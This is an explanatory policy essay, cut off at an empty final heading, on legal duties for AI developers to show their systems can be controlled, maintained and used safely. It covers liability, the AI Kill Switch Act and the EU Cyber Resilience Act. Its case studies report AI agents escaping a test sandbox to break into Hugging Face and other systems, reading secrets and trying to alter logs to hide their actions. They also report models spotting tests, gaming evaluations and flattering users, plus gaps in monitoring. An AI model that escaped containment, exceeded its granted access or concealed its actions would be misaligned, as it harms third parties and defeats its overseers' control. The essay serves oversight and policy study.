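# Making AI developers prove their systems can be controlled, maintained and used safely: duties, liability and charges

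## What is being proposed, and why would developers not do it unprompted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the firms that train AI models or direct their training. Their customers include members of the public and deployers, which are businesses that use a model or build it into their own products. Some lawyers, computer scientists and campaign groups want developers to have duties like those of other manufacturers. Developers would have to show that a system can be controlled, maintained and used safely, and would bear a cost if that proved false.

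Many proposals only require developers to show that their systems are safe, or only make them bear the cost. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, drafted a model bill in July that concentrates on the cost. It would class frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as products, and their developers as manufacturers. Prior approval systems, like the one for prescription drugs, concentrate on making developers show that their products are safe.

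### Three properties

A system is governable when people with authority over it can understand, direct, correct and stop it in time to prevent harm. It is maintainable when engineers can trace, repair and re-test faults that appear after release, for as long as the system is in use. It is safely usable when its intended users can operate it under real working conditions without causing serious harm. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

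New York City could control MyCity, the chatbot it launched to help residents run businesses, in the basic sense that it could take the chatbot offline. But according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the chatbot told business owners they could legally take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Owners who followed that advice would have broken the law, so the chatbot was not safe to use. It was also hard to maintain, because no one at City Hall had written instructions that produced the wrong answers, and engineers therefore had no faulty line of code to find.

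A system can be safe to use but hard to maintain. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes a hypothetical manufacturer that sells software for reading MRI scans and promises that it will learn from radiologists' reviews, but accidentally leaves that feature out. Radiologists who check the software's readings may use it safely for years, but their corrections never reach it. The hospital can switch the software off but cannot improve it.

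A system can also be maintainable without being controllable or safe to use. For example, a wholesaler might place orders through an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps through other software. The agent's developer logs every step and can ship a tested repair within a day. But the agent spends the firm's money faster than any manager can read the log, and it often misreads clerks' instructions, so each repair comes after the firm has already lost money.

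### Where the idea comes from

Much of the reasoning comes from *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2019). She starts from the premise that people make AI on purpose and so are responsible for it by default. Machine learning does not change this. Somebody still chooses the learning method and the training data, picks the tests, and uses them to decide when the model is ready for release. Those are design decisions, and a developer can document all of them. An inspector can then ask for the records before licensing a product, after a complaint, or on a routine visit. A developer with good records can demonstrate due diligence, the care that a responsible firm takes. Bryson suggests that the law treat the absence of such care as a form of negligence.

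Bryson argues that developers can be audited even though nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs. Auditors don't examine the synapses of a company's employees; they look for evidence that people followed proper procedures. Testers can also vary a system's inputs, watch what changes, and report the odds of various outcomes, much as doctors do for treatments. In a later talk, covered in InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, she said that a firm that cannot tell whether its system's outputs are acceptable should not deliver the product. She places liability on the company as a whole rather than on individual programmers.

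One gap in this argument is that good records can prove a developer was careful by the standards of its day even if nobody can stop its system in time. Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, thought this a small worry. They considered the technical problems of control fairly well understood and thought the main shortage was of political will to hold makers accountable.

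The word "governable" has a separate, military source. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, including governability. The department committed to designing systems that fulfil their intended functions, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways after deployment. The principle set policy for the department but did not give an injured outsider any claim against a supplier.

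### The incidents of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 turned these arguments into an active dispute. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and firms share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents a cybersecurity exam inside a closed test environment, but they got out and went looking for the answers. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline Forlini (2026) compiled in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

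The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained access to production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face was the main victim, but OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into four accounts on four other services. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI itself.

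Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring. Its staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and went to the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that the company hosts. The company still did not know whose agents had attacked it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI read the disclosure and asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected too. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and it named itself publicly the next day.

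OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

The breach also showed that safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff then switched to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

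OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the worst incident, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

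Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* later included government websites in the list of targets, and again the developers had not known.

How far these cases count against Bryson and Theodorou's confidence is debatable. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites the security specialist Jake Williams, who called the July breach a control failure and said that a model able to do such things was never fully contained. On that reading, the engineering was available and OpenAI fell short of it, as Bryson's account would predict. But the breach shows that a capable developer will not automatically get containment right.

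### Ways to put the cost on the developer

Hugging Face's clean-up is an example of an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out. OpenAI ran the test and would have benefited from its results, but Hugging Face had to rebuild its own servers. Liability, regulation and charges are different ways to make those who cause such costs bear them.

Liability applies after the harm has happened. The usual rule is negligence, under which a firm pays if it failed to take reasonable care. The injured party normally carries the burden of proof, which means it loses on any disputed fact it cannot establish. Hugging Face, for example, would have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped the tests after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI held the evidence for that, and much of it became public only because OpenAI chose to publish a report. The Future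 of Life Institute (2026), which is campaigning for a bill, makes this problem central to its argument. It says victims cannot prove their case because they cannot see the design, training and safety choices made inside a few laboratories. This overstates the problem a little. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, observes that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event alone.

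Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples of flying rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. He would treat the development of frontier models in much the same way. Product law has a milder version, in which the claimant need not prove carelessness but must still show a defect in the product's making, design or warnings.

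A risk charge is a tax or fee set by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage, its expected harm is $1 million, and the developer would pay that sum whether or not any damage occurred.

Proof before release differs from all of these because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must satisfy somebody that the system is acceptable. If the evidence is thin, the product stays off the market. Under liability, the product can be released anyway, and thin evidence usually counts against the victim. Requiring prior proof also means somebody must decide in advance how much risk is tolerable. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts this against approval systems, since regulators would have to decide while experts still disagree about the dangers. A court awarding damages can judge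 what happened without settling that disagreement. But compensation is a poor remedy for harms that no firm could pay for or that money could not repair, and those are the harms that most worry advocates of prior proof.

### Why firms would hold back

A developer that delays a release by a month to test its controls more thoroughly bears the whole cost of the delay, including the loss of customers to rivals. Most of the benefit goes to strangers who will never know that they avoided an accident. A firm that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore test less than it would if it also counted the gains and losses of those strangers, and competition increases what it loses with each week of delay.

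*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk over three rounds of anonymous questioning. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that make unsafe releases more likely, tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave them a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, using thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures are pooled opinions that can't be checked against a record of past cases. The experts held developers and governance bodies most responsible for reducing the risks, and judged users and the public most vulnerable to them.

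Contracts can widen that gap. According to the Future of Life Institute's model bill, developers routinely disclaim liability in their agreements with business customers, which shifts it to firms with little ability to test the underlying model. Bryson advises those customers to demand contracts that pass damages back up the supply chain, which presumes that they have the bargaining power to get such terms. Users cannot close the gap by being careful, either. The forum essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* points out that even easy precautions fail when millions of people must remember them every time, so only the designer can prevent misuse in the aggregate.

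Developers do have reasons of their own to take care. OpenAI lost some of its secrets in the July breach and suffered a good deal of embarrassment. It paused some model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and told organisations of intrusions they did not know about. Business customers also want systems that do not damage their operations.

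Existing law applies some pressure too. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over alleged harms from ChatGPT, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents about the July breach. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. He also expects the next victim to have an easier case, saying in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that proving such an incident foreseeable should not be so hard "now that it's begun to happen".

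These counter-reasons complicate the economic explanation. In June, OpenAI's staff let the tests continue even though the company's own secrets were at stake. That looks more like misjudgement than a calculated saving at other people's expense. The prospect of larger damages might not have changed the decision that day, but it might have changed earlier ones, such as how many people were watching and what authority they had to stop a test.

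Reputation, customers and courts can hold a developer to account only if somebody finds out what went wrong. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered learned of it from Anthropic, up to three months later, and Anthropic looked for such incidents only because OpenAI had been caught up in a public scandal. Even a fully informed victim may decline to act. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but said in the same remarks that his company would not sue for now.

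## What would show that an AI system can be controlled?

A developer that says its system is under control may mean that people can see what the system does, approve or limit its actions, stop it, or undo its effects, or that somebody has real authority to do all this. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The wholesaler's purchasing agent spends money faster than a manager can read its log. To show that managers can see what it does, the developer could compare the log with the firm's bank statements and look for payments missing from the log. To show that they can limit it, a tester could tell the agent to place an order above its spending cap and check that the bank refuses the payment. A tester should also press the stop button on a busy morning and time how long orders keep going out. Undoing orders depends on the suppliers, so the developer would have to try to cancel a batch and count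 how many suppliers agree. It is harder to test whether staff have the authority to stop the agent, but an inspector could ask which employee may halt purchasing on a Saturday night without ringing a director, and whether anyone has ever done so.

OpenAI's decision to continue its tests after the alert of 27 June shows why the authority to stop a system needs its own check. In a letter described in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the company, alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let them continue for weeks. This is a politician's allegation, based on what OpenAI chose to disclose. If he is right, a better off switch would not have helped, because OpenAI could already have stopped the tests.

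### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals almost entirely with stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named itself as the source of the breach. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), argues that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene.

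The bill applies to companies that meet three conditions. They must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. They must offer the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. They must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. The bill could therefore cover deployers with large enough sales as well as developers. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

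These thresholds are a starting point, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The Secretary would weigh the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology and its importance for national security.

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

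- stop inference, the process by which a model produces its outputs;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not specify how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. For milder steps, Lieu's office describes a "graduated response framework", but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating one. The bill lists measures such as slowing the system, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

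Four kinds of incident can trigger an emergency order: a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; or it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

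The loss-of-control definition is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of these would arguably meet the definition if they happened in ordinary use, so in practice the Secretary would have to decide which incidents deserved an order.

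The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and activity data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks the confirmation through an audit, activity data or an inspection.

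The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't, the request is refused. A company that files at the last moment could wait a week with its system switched off. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A company that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defies an emergency order faces up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider the company's culpability, record and good faith, and whether it came forward voluntarily. Minor or technical violations that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery do not count.

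The bill does not require the switch to be tested before an emergency. CISA would verify compliance only after an order, and its standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary. The Secretary might require drills in the rules, but otherwise a company could fail to discover that its switch doesn't work until an emergency. The public would also learn little, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests.

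The other gap is that the bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach, even though Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to it. An incident counts only if it occurs outside red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. The bill's text does not settle whether the breach would count.

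Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, because for a week after it ended nobody knew whose agents were responsible, so the Secretary would have had nobody to send an order to. Thierer also warns, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and do no more. That danger is greater if the standard only requires a switch to exist.

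Supporters expect the bill to help business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, many developers would build shutdown switches without a law, and the bill would mainly affect the rest.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which will give him a say over the next House's agenda. The recent record of AI bills is discouraging, however, because none of the 11 other AI bills that cleared a House committee in the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026),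 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### The control factors in the model liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures, has a court ask after a particular harm whether somebody could have prevented it, whereas the Kill Switch Act has an official check whether a company has certain abilities. Section 7(b) of the model bill tells the court to consider whether the model gave people a "genuine capacity" to "understand, direct, and countermand" what it did, to help decide whether the model was defective.

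The kind of control required depends on how independently the model works. If a person directs it interactively, the court asks whether that person could approve each action or output. If a person only supervises it, the court looks for live monitoring and a way to intervene. If the model works on its own within a limited field, developers should have set its boundaries during design, and somebody should be able to monitor, update and halt it.

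The court then asks whether the system's operators had enough information about the model's behaviour to spot a risk, and whether they could intervene at the right point and in time, given how fast the model acts and how easily its actions can be reversed. It also considers whether their organisation gave them real authority to override the model, and whether the controls were practicable under realistic working conditions.

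The last and most important provision of Section 7(b) says that a control that exists as a technical feature but is impractical to use does not by itself rule out a defect. Suppose the wholesaler's agent completes a day's orders in four seconds, and its stop button is three menus deep in an administrator's console. Having the button might be enough under the Kill Switch Act, but under the model bill the injured wholesaler could reply that nobody could have reached it in time. The provision would not by itself make the product defective.

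Two other provisions would encourage developers to collect evidence in advance. Courts would consider whether the developer tested its controls under realistic conditions as well as in the laboratory. Developers would also have to keep records for at least six years, including records of who had authority to override or shut down the model. If the records were missing, a court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

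This flexibility creates uncertainty, because a developer cannot know in advance what a court will regard as "genuine" or "appropriate" under section 7(b), and two courts may disagree. The Kill Switch Act is clearer about the four abilities a developer must have, but those abilities are of limited use if the harm happens before anyone uses them.

### Four cases

A developer can turn off a hosted chatbot because it runs on computers the developer owns or rents. Turning it off for only some users can be harder. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan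 bill*. Companies would have the same difficulty meeting the Kill Switch Act's requirement to suspend particular users whenever they cannot tell which users pose the risk.

The model bill would require more of a chatbot. New York could take its MyCity chatbot offline, but that power was no help while nobody in charge recognised that the chatbot's advice was unlawful. Users' freedom to ignore the advice was a weak form of approval, because a shop owner who knew enough employment law to catch the mistake would have had little reason to ask. A court would therefore look at whether the people running the chatbot had the information to notice a pattern of bad answers.

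An agent is hard to control because it may finish acting before anyone looks. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, an average of one every 25 seconds over five full days. A reviewer who spent one minute on each action would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

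Stopping inference prevents an agent's next action but leaves the earlier ones in place. None of the four abilities in the Kill Switch Act reverses an action already taken. The wholesaler whose agent has ordered 10,000 unwanted chairs would still owe for them, and its losses would almost certainly fall far short of $100 million. The model bill fits this case better because its test covers speed and reversibility. A developer could meet that test by holding large orders in a queue for an hour so that a manager could cancel them. But the wholesaler bought the agent for its speed, which the delay would reduce.

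Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to rank emergency patients by urgency. The developer can easily stop the model, but doing so may hurt patients. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about continuity of service for business customers in general. Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives an order can ask for reconsideration, so the hospital cannot, even though it might go without the model for the week that the petition takes. The June suspension suggests how this could happen, since American users lost access because of a restriction aimed at foreigners.

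The Kill Switch Act recognises the problem by including a switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model among the measures for the Secretary to consider. An earlier version helps only if the developer keeps it running and it does not have the same fault. The model bill's questions about realistic conditions and real authority suggest a more demanding test. If the emergency department cannot function without the model, its doctors will not dare to switch it off. The hospital could test whether it can cope by turning the model off for a night, working with the backup and measuring how long patients wait, but the developer cannot produce that evidence alone.

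Open-weight models are the hardest case for both bills because a developer can shut down only the copies running on its own machines. A developer that publishes weights without offering a hosted service would probably fall outside the Kill Switch Act. A large company that hosts the model for paying customers could fall within it, but could shut down only its own service. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies release model weights. A wider definition would cover more developers, but they still could not control copies that other people have already downloaded.

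The model bill would still hold the developer responsible. It treats those who release weights as manufacturers if the release enabled the harmful use, and it does not excuse them for alterations they should have expected. Yet the test in section 7(b) is whether "a natural person" could have prevented the harm, and that person need not work for the developer. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can stop it at any time, and nobody in Washington or California can switch it off by mistake. A criminal who runs the same model can also stop it but does not want to. Whether people can control an open-weight model therefore depends on who runs it, which the developer cannot know when it publishes the weights.

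### How much a developer can demonstrate today

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that many AI agents already work too fast and in too great a volume for humans to closely supervise every action. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, says METR knows of no company that has strict requirements for human oversight of its internal agents' actions.

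Even when an agent asks a person to approve each step, approval can become a formality. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, from Understanding AI, describes a trial of Claude Code, a programming agent that requested permission before potentially harmful commands. The writer often did not understand what the commands would do or why they were needed, soon tired of the requests, and gave blanket permission for many common commands. He remains optimistic, arguing that people have always delegated work to others whose aims may differ from their own, and that many of the techniques for supervising employees should work on agents too. A firm that limits what a junior buyer can spend can put the same limit on an agent. The analogy weakens as the number of actions grows, because few managers supervise an employee who acts every 25 seconds around the clock.

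The best recent evidence on how well automated monitoring works comes from two outside researchers, one each from the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, who examined OpenAI's internal system between 21 July and 11 August. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. This figure measures only coverage. A monitor can receive all of an agent's traffic and still miss the one action that matters, or raise an alert that staff then disregard.

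The researchers also found weaknesses in the monitoring itself. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators have not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive passages. The evaluators assessed the system as of 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so its coverage may have improved since. The review still shows that outsiders can check a developer's claim that it can monitor its agents, if the developer gives them access.

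Logs are also limited as evidence, because agents may be able to alter them. TechSpot reports that the agents behind the July breach experimented with altering their records to conceal how they had completed tasks. An inspector would want records that the agents cannot change, such as those kept by another company.

Testing can quantify some claims about control. If a tester presses a stop button 300 times and it works every time, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. (If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.) Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes roughly 300,000 trials without a failure. Anthropic's three break-ins were spread over so many test runs that a sample of a few thousand might well have contained none.

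This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful with recent models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real-world use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told the same Senate hearing as Painter that the tools for detecting misaligned models are getting worse (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). He has a professional interest in the subject, but his warning agrees with the international report. Testing controls under realistic conditions, as the model bill encourages, helps only as long as the model cannot tell the test from real use.

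Models' ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence for some forms of control much more than others. A bank that refuses payments above $5,000 will refuse them whether or not the agent has recognised a test, and a server without power produces no outputs. Developers can demonstrate limits of this kind today, along with the ability to switch off a hosted model and the share of its activity that monitors cover. They cannot yet use test results to demonstrate that a capable model will obey a stop instruction or stay within its task in real use. A limit outside the model protects people only while the model does not get around it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded after the July breach that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

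Authority is difficult to prove because a drill can show that the person on call knows how to stop an agent and is allowed to, but not that they will do it when the alert is ambiguous and a halt would lose the company a week's work. A record of real stoppages is better evidence, especially if it includes false alarms that nobody was punished for. Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity tests in July would count as such evidence.

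## What would show that a system can be maintained and used safely?

Stopping a system prevents further harm only while it stays off. Before the wholesaler turns its purchasing agent back on, someone has to find out why it ordered 10,000 chairs, fix the fault and check that the fix worked. The clerks who use the agent also need a fair chance of noticing when it goes wrong again.

### Repairing a trained model

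If an ordinary program orders ten times too many chairs, a programmer can usually find the line that misplaces the decimal point, change it and leave the rest alone. A trained model, like the one behind New York's MyCity chatbot, has no such line. The lawyer Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that developers induce a neural network's logic through training rather than writing it, and that it is extremely hard to make sure billions of parameters never produce an error in a rare case. The same parameters also serve many tasks, so retraining a purchasing agent to read quantities correctly may change how it reads delivery dates.

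In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and the company restored the earlier version within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that none of its release tests had tracked this behaviour, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Developers can correct a model's behaviour without retraining it by adding written instructions, filtering its outputs or blocking certain actions from outside the model. These repairs are quick and don't change the model's parameters, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A filter that stopped the MyCity chatbot from discussing workers' tips would not have corrected its advice on firing people.

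A model can also go wrong without being changed, because the world changes. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that training data go stale, a problem known as concept drift, and that periodic retraining may fix it. But retraining is expensive and, as with testing before release, the firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, so it may let the model get worse.

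Deployers have the opposite problem when a developer changes a system too much. A hospital may have spent months checking one version of a hosted model against its own patients. If the developer withdraws that version, the hospital's test results apply to a product it can no longer use. But keeping every old version running is costly and leaves known faults in service. Kretschmer and colleagues add that the business in direct contact with users may lack the knowledge, technology or power to offer any remedy.

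Good evidence of maintainability would start with version records. For each order, the agent's developer should be able to say which model, instructions, filters and tools were in use, so that an engineer can reproduce a fault. The engineer then needs regression tests, which check that a repair has not broken something that used to work. Suppose the old version handles 1,960 of 2,000 sample orders correctly and the repaired one handles 1,970. The repair may still have introduced 25 new errors while correcting 35 old ones. An inspector would want to see those 25 orders, since one of them might be for a hospital's oxygen.

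Monitoring after release picks up faults that the samples missed, provided somebody reads the results. The developer should also practise rolling back to an earlier version and time how long it takes. Restoring the model alone may not be enough if the new version has changed the format of the firm's stock database. Customers also need a stated support period and a plan for retiring the system, with enough notice to test a replacement while the old version still runs.

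A developer could have all these documents and still repair faults badly. The most persuasive evidence is a record of how many faults customers reported, how long each repair took and how many faults came back. A new product has no such record, which is one reason to make the developer commit in advance to supporting it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The nearest existing duty of this kind is in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It covers "products with digital elements", which include hardware and software from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must handle security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long the product will probably stay in use. Five years is the minimum, except for products with a shorter expected life. Manufacturers must also tell buyers at the time of purchase the month and year in which support ends, and keep each security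 update available for at least ten years after its release.

During the support period, the manufacturer must keep a list of the product's software components, fix flaws without delay, test the product regularly and normally supply security updates free of charge. Where technically feasible, it must deliver those updates separately from new features, so that customers can install a fix without accepting other changes. This would be difficult for a developer who retrains a model, because the fix and any side effects come in the same set of parameters.

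The Act also allows a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software to fix flaws in the latest version only, as long as users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware and software. A similar condition would help deployers of AI models, but a hospital's main expense would probably be testing the new version on its patients, which the Act does not mention.

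One part of the law, the duty to report, has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the portal that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the day the duty took effect. A manufacturer files one report with a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale.

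According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a previously unknown flaw triggers the reporting duty only if there is evidence that somebody has exploited it maliciously. The 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. A firm that investigates slowly might therefore argue that the period had not begun.

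The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, although the reporting duty covers older products too. A manufacturer that breaks the main duties or fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €500 million.

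But many AI systems fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of guidance that the European Commission issued in July, explains that the Act covers software only if users receive it and operate it on their side. Software that runs remotely is usually a service, and other EU cybersecurity rules cover many cloud services. A chatbot on a website would therefore normally be outside the Act. However, remote processing can count as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act could therefore cover both a phone app and the model behind it if the app's maker also runs the model. If the wholesaler's agent is an installed program that calls another company's hosted model, the Act probably covers the program but not the model.

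Free open-weight models are another doubtful case. Under the guidance, a developer that gives away open-source software does not place it on the market, unless the developer makes money from it in certain other ways. But the Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, and a developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training code and data private.

The larger limitation is that the Act covers only security. An agent that misreads orders and a chatbot that gives unlawful advice both need repair, but neither fault necessarily gives an attacker a way in. Even if the reporting duty had been in force in July, that month's breach would probably not have triggered it, because the duty covers attacks on a manufacturer's product and OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Lawmakers could copy the support period, free repairs and deadlines into a law on AI faults in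 general, but they would first have to define a fault, which is easier for a security hole than for bad advice.

Under the Act, an update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the essential requirements. The manufacturer must then assess the product again, but need not repeat tests on unchanged parts. When a model is retrained often, it may be hard to tell which parts those are. Orrick notes that the Commission has left the Act's relationship with the EU's AI Act for possible later guidance.

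### Agreeing on changes in advance

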